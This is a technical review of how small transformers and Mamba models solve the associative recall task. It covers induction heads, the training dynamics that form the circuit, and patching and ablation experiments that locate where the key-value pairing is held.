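# Associative recall circuits in small transformers: how they are located and what happens when parts are removed

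## The recall task and the parts of a small transformer

Associative recall is a task in which a neural network reads a list of key-value pairs, then a single key, and has to give the value that stood beside that key in the list. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, illustrate it with this input:

A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C

The first eight symbols form four pairs (A with 2, C with 3, F with 9, D with 1). The final C is the query, and the correct answer is 3. The task is trivial for a person, but researchers want to know how a network does it. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, needs very few parts to solve it, and researchers can analyse such a small transformer almost completely. That makes recall a good test of methods meant to find the parts of a network responsible for a behaviour.

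The pairs change from one input to the next, so C may go with 3 here and with 8 the next time. *Tasklets* (Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to separate recall from memorisation. In memorisation, a key keeps the same value throughout training, so the weights can store the pair. In recall, the pair exists only in the current input, so the weights have to store a procedure for looking it up. A network that had learned only to name one of the values in the list would be right a quarter of the time on the example above, and about 3% of the time with 32 pairs.

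### Where the task came from

The task began as a test for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry what they have read in a state of fixed size. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka used it in *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), where they gave such a network an external memory to write to and read from. The network saw a list of two to six items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then saw one of the items again and had to produce the item that followed it in the list. This version had no separate keys and values. The network with external memory reached almost zero error within about 30,000 training episodes, while an LSTM, the standard recurrent network of the time, had not done so after a million.

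They also examined the memory and found that the network stored a compressed summary of each item. When the query came, the network recomputed the queried item's summary, found the matching location, and moved one place along. Trained transformers use much the same method.

Danihelka and colleagues introduced explicit pairs in *Associative Long Short-Term Memory* (2016), where networks read assignments of values to variables and then reported the value of one variable. Later that year, Ba, Hinton and colleagues, in *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past*, used strings of letters and digits such as "c9k8j3f1??c", for which the answer is 9. Because the query comes last, a recurrent network has to remember every pair. With only 20 recurrent units, an LSTM got 61% of the answers wrong, while their network, which had an additional set of fast-changing weights, got under 2% wrong.

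By the 2020s, researchers were comparing transformers with models that need less compute for long inputs. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) tested one such family, the recurrent designs called state space models, on recall. Two existing state space models, with two layers each, scored 86% and 78%, compared with 100% for a two-layer attention model and 25% for guessing. Fu and colleagues then designed a new layer, H3, with recall in mind, and it scored 99.8%.

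*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023; a different Arora) reported that several efficient designs, including H3, could solve the recall test but still predicted real text worse than transformers. On average, 82% of the shortfall came from tokens that completed a word pair already seen in the same text, though such tokens made up only 6.4% of the total. The old test had one query, at a fixed place, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. The paper replaced it with multi-query associative recall, which applies the same rule at every position $i$. If the token at $i$ also occurred at an earlier position $j$, the model must output the token at $j+1$. The example above might then end in C, A, D and require 3, 2, 1. With a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, two-layer attention models solved this task at every length tested, up to 512 tokens, using vectors of only 64 numbers. The other designs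 needed vectors with at least as many numbers as the input had tokens.

Training may explain some of that gap. Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, found that recurrent models learn multi-query recall only within a narrow range of learning rates (the step size of training), which a coarse search can miss. With a finer search, Mamba, a state space model, solved the task at sequence lengths where it had seemed to fail. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a design cannot do the task. Transformers learned it across a wide range of learning rates, which makes it easier to train many of them and study their internals.

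Researchers still use recall as a quick test of new designs. In November 2026, Zuhri and colleagues ran three versions of it on 24 architectures, and attention clearly performed best. A month earlier, Abbott and Machta (2026), in *An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning*, used a small, related task to show that a simulated analogue circuit could do something that a plain multi-layer perceptron learns only with great difficulty.

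### The parts

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) provides the description of a transformer that most circuit work relies on. The input is a sequence of tokens, the units the network processes. In recall tasks each symbol is one token, so the example has nine tokens. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, and the network also receives information about each token's position.

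From then on, every position has its own running vector, the residual stream. Each component (one attention head or one MLP layer) reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream at a position is the embedding plus the sum of everything that components have added there so far, so it makes sense to speak of one component's contribution and to try subtracting it. The network as a whole is not linear, however, because what a later component adds depends on what earlier ones added, and seldom in simple proportion.

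Attention heads move information between positions. From the stream $x_i$ at each position a head computes three vectors: a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It scores position $j$ as a source for position $i$ by the dot product of $q_i$ and $k_j$. A softmax function turns the scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and only the current position and earlier ones take part. The head's output at position $i$ is

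$$W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j .$$

Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head's computation has two separable parts. $W_Q$ and $W_K$ determine which positions the head reads from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information it moves and the form in which that information is added to the residual stream.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layer works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. It can transform information already at a position but cannot bring in information from other positions.

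A normalisation step rescales the stream before each component reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation, while a common variant only divides by their root mean square. Both divisors depend on the whole vector, so changing one component's contribution slightly rescales all the others when later components read the stream.

A final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the network's answer. In the example, the logits that matter are those at the ninth position, where 3 should score highest. The stream there initially contains only C, and the 3 is five positions back. MLP layers cannot read from other positions, so at least one attention head has to bring the 3 to the ninth position.

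### Two meanings of "key" and "value"

The words "key" and "value" mean different things in the task and in an attention head. In the task, the key is the token C and its value is the token 3. In a head, keys and values are vectors, and every position has one of each, so the positions of the 3 and the F both have an attention key and an attention value. From here on, "key" and "value" without a qualifier mean the tokens of the task.

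*Test-time regression* (2025) explains that designers have traditionally computed the attention key and the attention value from the same position, whereas a pair in the recall task occupies two neighbouring positions. At the final C, the query of a first-layer head can match the attention key of the earlier C quite well. But the attention value at that position also comes from C, so the head would copy a C. The 3 is at the next position, and nothing there connects it with C yet.

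The model has to combine information from neighbouring tokens before the lookup can work. Okpekpe and Orvieto's results are consistent with this. Their one-layer transformers did no better than guessing at any width they tried, while two-layer transformers solved the task. A one-layer transformer also solved it once they added a short convolution, an operation that blends each position with the few before it. Ordinary transformers usually solve the task with two attention heads in succession, the second of which is an induction head.

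### Circuits, and ways to break them

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. To claim to have found the circuit for recall is to claim that particular heads and MLP layers produce the behaviour through particular connections, and that the rest of the network could be removed without much harm to recall. This claim has to be tested by intervening on the network. Diagrams of attention weights are not enough, since a head may attend to the right position and still have no effect on the answer.

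Activation patching replaces a component's output on one input with its output on another. Ablation removes a component's contribution by fixing its output or editing its weights. Researchers treat the results of both as evidence that a component is responsible for a behaviour, but Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, points out that a patch changes a single run of the network, while a weight edit changes every later run. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same component.

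An ablation that does damage can do it in three ways, shown here with invented cases:

- Degradation is a graded loss of accuracy with no single systematic error: a network that always answered 3 now does so seven times in ten, and otherwise gives 2, 9, 1 or some digit that was not in the list.
- Collapse leaves the network applying one branch of a conditional rule to every input: after a plus sign it should give the value of C, and after a minus sign the value of the next key in the list, but it now answers 3 in both cases.
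- Dissociation destroys one behaviour and spares another: a network trained both to recall values and to name the first letter of the list can no longer produce the 3, yet still names A.

Accuracy alone does not separate a network that has lost the distinction between plus and minus signs, but still has an intact lookup, from one whose lookup has become unreliable. If half the inputs carry a plus sign and half a minus sign, the first network scores about 50%, and the second might too if it is badly degraded. Separating the two cases requires looking at the wrong answers.

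### Why researchers train small networks for this

Wrong answers in a recall task can suggest which step failed. If the network answers the example with 9, it has found a value from the wrong pair. If it answers C, it has matched the key but failed to move on to the neighbour, and if it answers F, it has moved one step too far. A digit that appears nowhere in the list suggests that it has retrieved nothing. A designer can also build the task so that a particular fault produces a particular token. Khemais did this with a task in which a marker indicates which of two ways the network should read the query, so that using either reading when the other is correct gives one predictable wrong answer.

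Such a classification is possible only because the correct algorithm is known in advance. The procedure for recall can be stated in one sentence, whereas nobody can write down the procedure by which a person or a large language model continues a paragraph of prose. The open question is which components carry out each step of recall. Arora, Rathi and colleagues argue for looking inside the model because a synthetic task isolates one behaviour that calls for a particular mechanism, and a researcher who reports only accuracy does not use that advantage.

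Small transformers can also be tested exhaustively. A transformer with two layers and four heads in each has ten components, counting the two MLP layers. These form 1,023 combinations, and ablating all of them takes an afternoon of computing. GPT-3 has 96 layers, and even testing its components in pairs would be a large undertaking. Khemais ablated every non-empty subset of the components that a patching search had picked out in five trained networks, 39 subsets in all, and a pattern that had seemed to hold on the first 14 did not hold on the full set. One training run in the *Tasklets* benchmark, with a model of 150,000 to 200,000 parameters, takes about seven minutes on a single graphics card, so it is easy to train the same network again from a different random start and see whether the same circuit appears.

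The drawback is that the network was trained only for recall, so finding a lookup mechanism inside it is unsurprising. The mechanism is also probably tidier than it would be in a network that used the same heads for other tasks. Elhage and colleagues simplified further by mostly studying transformers without MLP layers and leaving normalisation out of their analysis. They called the lack of MLP layers a major weakness of the work.

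Results on a toy task can also fail to carry over to a slightly larger one. H3 scored 99.8% with a vocabulary of ten tokens. Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained H3 and other designs with 8,192 tokens and 32 pairs, and the average probability H3 gave the correct answer was at or below 2% at all five sizes they tried.

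## How attention heads look up a value

In "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C", a previous-token head in the first layer links the C to the 3 by copying each token to the position after it. An induction head in the second layer then finds the position after an earlier occurrence of the current token, C, and copies the token at that position, 3. Elhage and colleagues discovered and named induction heads in 2021 while analyzing two-layer transformers without MLP layers. Large language models also have induction heads. In *What needs to go right for an induction head*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) note that the heads appear in these models at about the same time as a sudden drop in the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

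### The lookup in five steps

Singh and colleagues divide the process into five steps, which are easiest to follow with made-up vectors. If the vocabulary contains only the eight tokens in the example, in the order A, C, D, F, 1, 2, 3, 9, each token can have a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own place and 0 everywhere else. C is then (0,1,0,0,0,0,0,0) and 3 is (0,0,0,0,0,0,1,0). The dot product of two such vectors is 1 if the tokens are the same and 0 if they differ.

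Suppose also that the residual stream at each position has three slots of eight numbers each (a token slot, a previous slot and an answer slot), plus some numbers that encode the position. At the start, the token slot contains the token and the other two slots are empty.

1. Attend to the previous token. At every position, the first-layer head puts all its attention on the position before. It uses only position information for this, so the tokens make no difference. The first position has nothing before it, so there the head attends to the first position itself.
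2. Copy that token. The head writes what it finds into the previous slot. Position 4 now has 3 in its token slot and C in its previous slot.
3. Route query, key and value. The second-layer head takes its query from the token slot, its attention key from the previous slot and its attention value from the token slot.
4. Match. The query at position 9 is C. The head compares it with the previous slot at all nine positions, and only position 4 has a C there.
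5. Copy to the output. The head writes the token from position 4, the 3, into the answer slot at position 9. The final matrix turns that slot into logits.

The match in step 4 gives a dot product of 1 at position 4 and 0 at the others. If the head used these scores directly, the softmax would give position 4 a weight of only 0.25. The head's weight matrices can scale the scores up, however. With a score of 5 against 0 at the eight other positions, the weight at position 4 is

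$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 8e^0} = \frac{148.4}{156.4} \approx 0.95 .$$

| Position | Token slot | Previous slot | Score against C | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | 0 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 2 | A | 0 | 0.006 |
| 3 | C | 2 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 4 | 3 | C | 5 | 0.949 |
| 5 | F | 3 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 9 | F | 0 | 0.006 |
| 7 | D | 9 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 8 | 1 | D | 0 | 0.006 |
| 9 | C | 1 | 0 | 0.006 |

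The answer slot at position 9 therefore contains 0.949 of a 3, 0.013 of a C (which occurs twice) and 0.006 of each other token, so the network outputs 3. A longer list needs a higher matching score. With 32 pairs and a query, a score of 5 would give the right position a weight of only 0.70, while a score of 10 would give it more than 0.99.

The head needs a separate answer slot for its output because the token slot at position 9 still holds C at full strength. If the head had added its output to the token slot, the values there would have been 1.01 for C and 0.95 for 3, and the network would have answered C.

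Real networks store the same information in directions of the residual stream rather than in labelled slots, and those directions depend on the network's random initialization. Singh and colleagues showed this by giving untrained networks a trained first layer. The second layer learned much faster when the first layer came from a network with the same initialization than when it came from one with a different initialization. The first layer worked well in both cases, but when the initializations differed, the untrained second layer was poorly aligned with its output. They therefore count routing as a separate step.

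### The same network without its previous-token head

If the previous-token head is removed, the previous slot stays empty at all nine positions. The second-layer head still computes its query for C, but every score is 0, so each position gets a weight of 1/9, or about 0.11. The answer slot fills with an even mixture of the whole list, with 0.22 of C and 0.11 of each other token.

The final matrix of a trained network would give letters low logits, because the answer is always a digit. The four values in the list, 2, 3, 9 and 1, are then tied, so the network guesses among them and is right a quarter of the time. Removing the second-layer head lowers accuracy further, because no information from the list reaches the answer slot. A network with ten digits in its vocabulary would then be right one time in ten.

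These figures hold for a network with one head for each job. Trained networks often have several heads for the same job, and Singh and colleagues found that removing a single head could have almost no effect.

### How one head feeds another

Information passes between the two heads through the residual stream. To show which of that information matters, Elhage and colleagues write the two parts of a head as matrix products, the query-key circuit $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the output-value circuit $W_O W_V$.

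Write $e_j$ for the embedding of the token at position $j$, and $M$ for the product $W_O W_V$ of the previous-token head. After the first layer, the stream at position $j$ is $e_j + M e_{j-1}$, leaving out position information. In the example, $M$ moves a token from the token slot to the previous slot. The second-layer head's score for position $j$, seen from position $i$, is then

$$(e_i + M e_{i-1})^\top\, W_Q^\top W_K\, (e_j + M e_{j-1}).$$

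Multiplying this out gives four terms. The lookup depends on the term $e_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K M e_{j-1}$, which compares the current token with the token just before position $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the first head's output enters the second head's attention key. A head's output can also enter another head's query or value. Singh and colleagues found that some first-layer heads in their networks also contributed to the second layer's attention values, whereas Elhage and colleagues saw little of this in theirs.

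Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, give weights that make the important term work, following a construction by Bietti and colleagues. They set the second layer's query matrix to the identity and its key matrix to

$$W_K = \sum_k e_k\,(M e_k)^\top ,$$

with one term for each token that can serve as a key. The term for C produces a high score when the query is C and the source position has received a copy of C from the head before. The construction does not need one-hot vectors. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly at right angles to each other, so the terms for different tokens hardly interfere.

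Elhage and colleagues checked whether the trained weights had this form by examining the eigenvalues of the matrices for matching and copying. Mostly positive eigenvalues suggest that a matrix pairs each token with itself. All the induction heads in their model scored close to the maximum on both matrices, though the researchers were not sure that eigenvalues were the best summary. They also gave the network a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times, so that knowing which words usually follow others could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token.

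That result shows that the heads perform a general lookup, but other networks may do the lookup differently. Elhage and colleagues mention a second algorithm that uses arithmetic on positions, which is possible when the residual stream contains position vectors. In outline, the network finds the earlier C, retrieves its position and looks one place further along. Both methods give the answer 3, so we can't tell from correct answers which one a network uses.

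### Why depth depends on the input format

The first layer is necessary only because each key and its value arrive as separate tokens. If each pair were a single token, as in (A,2) (C,3) (F,9) (D,1) C, the second position would contain both C and 3 from the start, and one head could match its query with the C part and copy the 3 part. The short convolution in Okpekpe and Orvieto's successful one-layer transformer has a similar effect. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) cites a proof by Strobl, Angluin and Frank that small one-layer transformers can evaluate a function whose table is part of the input, a task closely related to recall.

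With separate tokens, the size of a one-layer transformer has to grow at least in proportion to the input length $n$. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved this in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, measuring size as $hmp$, the product of the number of heads $h$, the vector dimension $m$ and the number of bits $p$ used for each number. A two-layer transformer can do the task with a fixed number of heads, a fixed vector dimension and about $\log n$ bits for each number, as long as the vocabulary is no larger than the input length.

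The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending a message. Alice has a string of $k$ bits, and Bob has a number $i$ and wants to know Alice's $i$-th bit. Alice can send only one message and does not know $i$, so the message needs at least $k$ bits. Together they write a recall input. Alice's bits are the values, and Bob fills in the keys, with a question mark as the $i$-th key and a 0 as every other key. A question mark at the end is the query, so the correct answer is Alice's $i$-th bit.

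In a one-layer transformer, the contribution of each of Alice's positions depends only on the bit there and its place in the input, because no earlier layer has added information about the neighbouring key. Alice can therefore add up her contributions without knowing Bob's keys. For each head, she sends Bob a weighted average of her value vectors and their total weight, which he combines with his own contributions to compute the answer. The message takes roughly $hmp$ bits and must contain at least $k$ bits, so $hmp$ must grow at least in proportion to $k$, and hence to the length of the input. The argument fails for two layers, since the first layer can change the vectors at Alice's positions according to Bob's keys.

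The theorem describes how size must grow with input length, so it does not show that one layer fails on nine tokens. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* similarly notes that proofs of this type do not establish that a given number of heads fails at every dimension and precision. Training results are more informative for short inputs. Okpekpe and Orvieto had difficulty training one-layer models on the task, and Sanford and colleagues report that Bietti and colleagues did too.

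Two layers are enough only if the first can identify the previous position. Wang and Sato show that a transformer with no position encoding can perform the lookup with three layers. Absolute encoding uses a different vector for every position, so the previous-token head must learn a separate link from each position to the one before. In a simplified training process with one gradient step per matrix, the strength of the link at position $t$ is proportional to $1/t$, so the head is weakest near the end of a long input. Relative encoding uses a single vector for "one place back", and Wang and Sato proved that this makes the link equally strong at every position. With their version of relative encoding, however, the head fails on tokens missing from the training data.

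### Lookups that need more than two layers

Some tasks need several lookups in a row. In "F 9 C F A C A", the query A leads to C, C leads to F, and F leads to 9. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) proves that a transformer needs at least $\log_3(2D)$ layers to follow a chain of $D$ lookups, where $D = 1$ is ordinary recall. The last position has to gather every token in the chain, and the number of tokens it has gathered can at most triple with each layer.

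The proof assumes that a position can attend to another only if they already share some information, and that it then receives everything stored there. It also leaves out the rule that a position can attend only to earlier ones. The number of layers needed can therefore be higher than the formula suggests. For ordinary recall, the formula gives 0.63, which would allow one layer, but more than one is needed.

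Muşat trained three transformers, each with 12 layers and one head per layer, on chains of three steps and traced their circuits by hand. In each network, the first useful head linked the two tokens of every pair, as a previous-token head does. The rest of the circuit differed between networks. All three used four heads, although three would have been enough.

The networks learned the chains only when they also had to output the intermediate tokens. Muşat trained 64 transformers, with one to eight layers, to output only the final token of a three-step chain, and none succeeded. A 24-layer network trained on a four-step chain with intermediate targets learned slowly for about 450 passes through the training data. Then an induction circuit appeared abruptly in layers 14 and 21, followed by a head in layer 22 that reused this circuit for the second step, and later by heads in layers 23 and 24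 for the remaining two steps.

A network may also need extra depth to work out where to read. In *Selective Induction Heads*, D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion (2025) generated sequences in which each token depended on the token a certain number of places back. That distance was fixed within each sequence but varied between sequences, so the network had to infer it. Transformers with three attention layers solved the task, but those with two did not. In the three-layer solution the researchers constructed, the first layer measures how well each possible distance explains each token, the second averages these measurements over the sequence, and the third copies from the distance that fits best. The attention patterns of trained networks looked the same.

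### How the circuit forms during training

Training has to produce both a previous-token head and an induction head, although neither is much use without the other. In experiments, the network first learns to guess among the values in the list and then learns the lookup, often suddenly.

In *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, Reddy (2024) trained transformers with two attention layers of one head each, followed by a three-layer MLP that chose the answer. Each input had eight pairs of items and labels, with the labels drawn from 32 possibilities. Early in training, the network learned to guess one of the eight labels in the input, which raised its chance of being right from 1 in 32 to 1 in 8. Its first layer still spread attention evenly. Accuracy on unfamiliar items then jumped to nearly 100%, just as the first layer began to attend to the previous token and the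 second to the correct label.

A head does not need to learn to attend to labels in general, as it does in the early phase, before it can learn to look up the right one. Reddy tested this with a simplified model in which three numbers separately controlled attention to the previous token, to positions whose previous token matched the query, and to labels in general. Fixing the third number at zero prevented the model from favouring labels, but the jump still occurred.

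Reddy attributes the sudden drop in loss to the way the operations are nested. The second layer's match depends on what the first layer has copied, and the answer depends on the match. Improving one operation has little effect while the others still work poorly, so the loss stays nearly flat for a long time and then falls steeply.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, worked out the order in which the parts appear. They first trained an ordinary two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLP layers. Its weights had the expected structure, with the first layer linking each position to the one before and the second matching the query with the copied token. They then simplified the network so that each layer concatenated its output with the existing vector instead of adding the two. For vectors of dimension $D$, the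 simplified network has $28D^2$ weights. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data have no preferred direction, training can change the weights in only 19 independent ways.

In experiments by Muşat and colleagues, only three of these 19 quantities became large, and together they made up an induction circuit. One controls attention from each label to the item before it, another controls the match between the query and the copied item, and the third controls how the retrieved label is copied to the output. When the researchers allowed only these three to change, the circuit formed in almost the same way and slightly faster.

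The circuit forms from back to front. Copying to the output develops first, because even an untrained attention layer returns an average of everything in the list, which includes the right answer. Matching develops next, helped by a weak signal from the untrained first layer. In the running example, uniform attention would give the 3 a mixture that is one quarter C, since C is one of the four tokens up to that point. The share of C would be one sixth for the 9, one eighth for the 1 and zero for the 2. The second layer can therefore begin to favour the 3 before a previous-token head exists. Training then strongly pushes the first layer to attend to the previous token, and the previous-token head soon forms.

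Muşat and colleagues also proved how training time grows with $N$, the number of pairs in the list. Copying appears after a time proportional to $N$ and the other two parts after a time proportional to $N^2$, so a list twice as long takes about four times as much training. The proof relies on further simplifications, such as always asking for the last pair, but training times in their experiments also grew quadratically.

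In studies of this kind, the parts develop together, so it is hard to tell which part is delaying the others. Singh and colleagues addressed this with a method they call clamping. From the first step of training, they fixed some of the network's activations at the values a perfect circuit would produce and let the rest of the network learn. Their transformers had two attention layers of eight heads each, vectors of 64 numbers and no MLP layers. Each input contained two labeled images and then a repeat of one of them, whose label the network had to give. With five possible labels, accuracy stayed near 50% for a while, as the network guessed between the two labels in the input, and then rose to 99.99%.

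The clamping experiments left only one second-layer head active. Step 3 is split in two below because routing the query and key is part of matching, while routing the value is part of copying.

| Steps fixed from the start | Steps left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 5 | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| 1 | 2 to 5 | Much the same |
| 1, 2 | 3 to 5 | Sharper drop, about 75,000 iterations |
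| 3 (value), 5 | 1, 2, 3 (query and key), 4 | Short plateau, then a drop of about 50,000 iterations |
| 1, 2, 3 (value), 5 | 3 (query and key), 4 | Nearly smooth decline |
| 1, 2, 3 (query and key), 4 | 3 (value), 5 | Smooth decline from the start |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits produce the sudden drop: the previous-token head (steps 1 and 2), the match (step 4 and its routing) and the copy to the output (step 5 and its routing). Three parts that learn smoothly on their own can produce a plateau together because each improves slowly while the others are poor. For example, suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ measure the quality of the parts, and the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$. Gradient descent then increases $a$ in proportion to $(1 - abc)\,bc$. This quantity is about 0.01 when all three numbers are 0.1, but 0.9 when $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ and $c$ are already 1.

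When Singh and colleagues used clamping to leave the copying step as the only part to learn, it developed smoothly. Its sudden change in normal training therefore came from its dependence on the other parts. This was not visible in networks saved at various points in normal training, where the copying step still seemed to develop suddenly even when the researchers perfected one part in each network. The main clamping results held for five different random starts.

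The method can also explain why some data delay the circuit's formation. Of the two steps, more kinds of image slowed only the learning of the match, and more labels slowed only the learning of the copy. Muşat and colleagues found instead that copying is learned first and easily. The results probably differ because one number controls copying for all labels in Muşat's model, whereas the network of Singh and colleagues had to learn how to turn each label into the corresponding output.

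## Where the pairing of key and value is held

An induction circuit joins the key C to its value 3 at the position of the 3, before the query arrives. A different network could keep the two separate until the query arrives and then do the whole lookup in one step. Both would answer 3, so Arora and colleagues distinguished them by checking where the information about the key was when it entered the second layer. They tested transformers and six designs that need less compute on long inputs.

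### Corrupting the key and restoring one position

On the running example, the test goes like this:

1. Run the network on "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C" and save the vector that enters the second layer at each position.
2. Replace the C in the list with another letter, which gives, say, "A 2 B 3 F 9 D 1 C", and run the network again. The query now matches nothing, and the probability of the answer 3 drops to about the level of guessing.
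3. Run the corrupted input once more, but at one position overwrite the vector entering the second layer with the saved one. If the 3 comes back, that vector held what the corruption had destroyed.

The researchers tried step 3 at the key (position 3), at the value (position 4) and at the query (position 9).

In an induction circuit, only restoring the value position, position 4, should recover the correct answer. After the corruption, the previous-token head copies a B to position 4 instead of a C. Restoring position 4 brings back the copied C, so the induction head can find the pair again. Restoring position 3 does not help because the induction head searches the copied letters, and the copy at position 4 is still a B. Restoring position 9 does not help either because it holds a C and a copied 1 in both runs.

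If restoring the query position brings back the 3, the first layer must already have fetched the answer. The query is the same in both runs, so the vector there can differ only through what the first layer brought from the list. Arora and colleagues call this direct retrieval because a single layer does all of it. If restoring the key position brings back the 3 instead, the first layer has left the key's information in place, and the second layer does the direct retrieval.

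### Transformers and Mamba compared

Each input had 32 key-value pairs, a divider and one query, and none of the 8,192 tokens could be both a key and a value. Every network had two layers and trained for 16 passes over 100,032 examples, with vectors 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 numbers wide. For each design and width, the researchers analysed the network with the best learning rate. The table gives the average probability of the correct answer at width 256, in percent.

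| Design | Intact input | Key corrupted | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |
| BaseConv | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 8.3 | 8.2 |
| H3 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

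Corrupting one token brought the transformer close to guessing among the 32 values, and restoring one vector at the value position recovered its full performance. This held at widths 32, 64 and 128. At width 16 the transformer had not learned the task, so there was no pairing to locate. The test is equally uninformative for BaseConv and H3, which hardly do better on the intact input than on the corrupted one.

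The Based model shows the same pattern as the transformer, but its first layer is a short convolution with no attention heads. The convolution is enough to bring the key's information to the value. Restoration at the value therefore shows where that information is, but not which component moved it there.

In Mamba, restoring the query position fully recovered the answer at widths 64, 128 and 256, but not at width 32. The width-32 network gave the right answer a probability of 74.4%, and restoring the key position brought back 70.9%, so retrieval did not happen until the second layer. Networks of the same design can therefore perform the same retrieval in different layers.

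If Mamba retrieves in one layer, it should not need a second. Arora and colleagues tested this by training one-layer networks. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba got 96.25% of the answers right, compared with 91.25% for a two-layer Mamba. One-layer transformers failed, and without position information, the accuracy of two-layer transformers at width 256 fell from 100% to 5.62%.

### Inside a Mamba layer

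A test at the boundary between layers cannot show how the first layer retrieved the answer. A Mamba layer has two parts that move information between positions. A short convolution mixes each position with the three before it, and a state space model then updates a running state with each mixture in order.

Arora and colleagues repeated the test inside the layer. They corrupted the key as before, but restored the convolution's output at a single position and averaged the results over 64 inputs. Ten of their Mamba networks had learned the task well enough to test. In nine, restoration worked at the next key, which is the F at position 5 in the example. In the tenth, a network of width 32, it worked at the value, in the second layer.

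The next key is an odd place to find this information, but the convolution's window at position 5 covers 2, C, 3 and F, so the C and the 3 can enter the state together from there. The corruption changes only the key, so the test tracks only the key. It is reasonable to infer that the 3 travels with it, but the test doesn't show this directly. The researchers concluded that Mamba does perform induction after all, if induction means first associating key and value and then retrieving by that association. They reached this conclusion without training new networks, just by moving the point of restoration from the edge of the layer to its interior.

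Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, place the pair at the value instead. The two findings are compatible, because they analysed one-layer networks whose convolution has a window of two. That window covers the C and the 3 at position 4, but only the 3 and the F at position 5.

They also worked out what happens next, in a simplified Mamba that keeps only the linear operations. The state is a matrix $h_t$, and at each position the layer computes

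$$h_t = h_{t-1} + u_t w_t^\top, \qquad y_t = h_t r_t .$$

Here $u_t$ is the content to store, $w_t$ the address to store it under, and $r_t$ the address to read from. In their circuit, the content is the current token, the writing address is the token before it, and the reading address is the current token again. The output at the query is therefore

$$y_9 = \sum_{j \le 9} u_j\,(w_j \cdot r_9) .$$

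With one-hot vectors, $w_j \cdot r_9$ is 1 if the token before position $j$ is a C and 0 otherwise. Only position 4 follows a C, so the output is 3. An induction head makes the same comparison. When Koren and colleagues multiplied out the weights of trained linear networks, only two terms were large, the one for this comparison and the one that passes the stored value to the output.

The formula also shows that Mamba adds every pair to one matrix and carries that matrix along, whereas a transformer keeps the pair at a position for later use. *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba*, by Huang, Sarabia and colleagues, had constructed a solution that, according to Koren and colleagues, gives each possible key its own coordinate in the state. Trained networks use fewer coordinates. One handled 512 possible keys with 32 coordinates by spreading each pair over all of them. The resulting matrix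 looks like noise, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary recovers the table of pairs.

Sharing one matrix causes a problem when a key occurs more than once. When Koren and colleagues asked for the value at a key's last occurrence, a one-layer network did no better than guessing among all the values that had appeared beside that key. They infer that the network had written all those values to the same place. A second layer solved the problem, apparently by subtracting the old value before writing the new one.

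Where a network holds a pairing depends on the point in the computation one examines, whether between layers or inside one. Between Mamba's layers, the answer is already at the query. At the output of the convolution, the key's information is at the next key or at the value, depending on the window. In the state, the pair has no position. A claim about location therefore needs to name the point examined. The claim that transformers hold the pair at the value refers to the input of the second layer.

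A larger model shows some evidence of the same shift. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification Circuit in Mamba* (2024) examined a pretrained Mamba on sentences in which the model has to name the person who receives something. The convolutions in layer 39 moved names one position forward, and that layer's state space model then stored them.

### Training Mamba without its convolution

If the convolution brings key and value together, Mamba should do poorly at recall without it. Arora and colleagues trained Mamba networks with convolution windows of four, three, two and one tokens, and others with no convolution. The networks failed to learn recall with no convolution or with a window of one, which contains only the current token. Performance jumped at a window of two.

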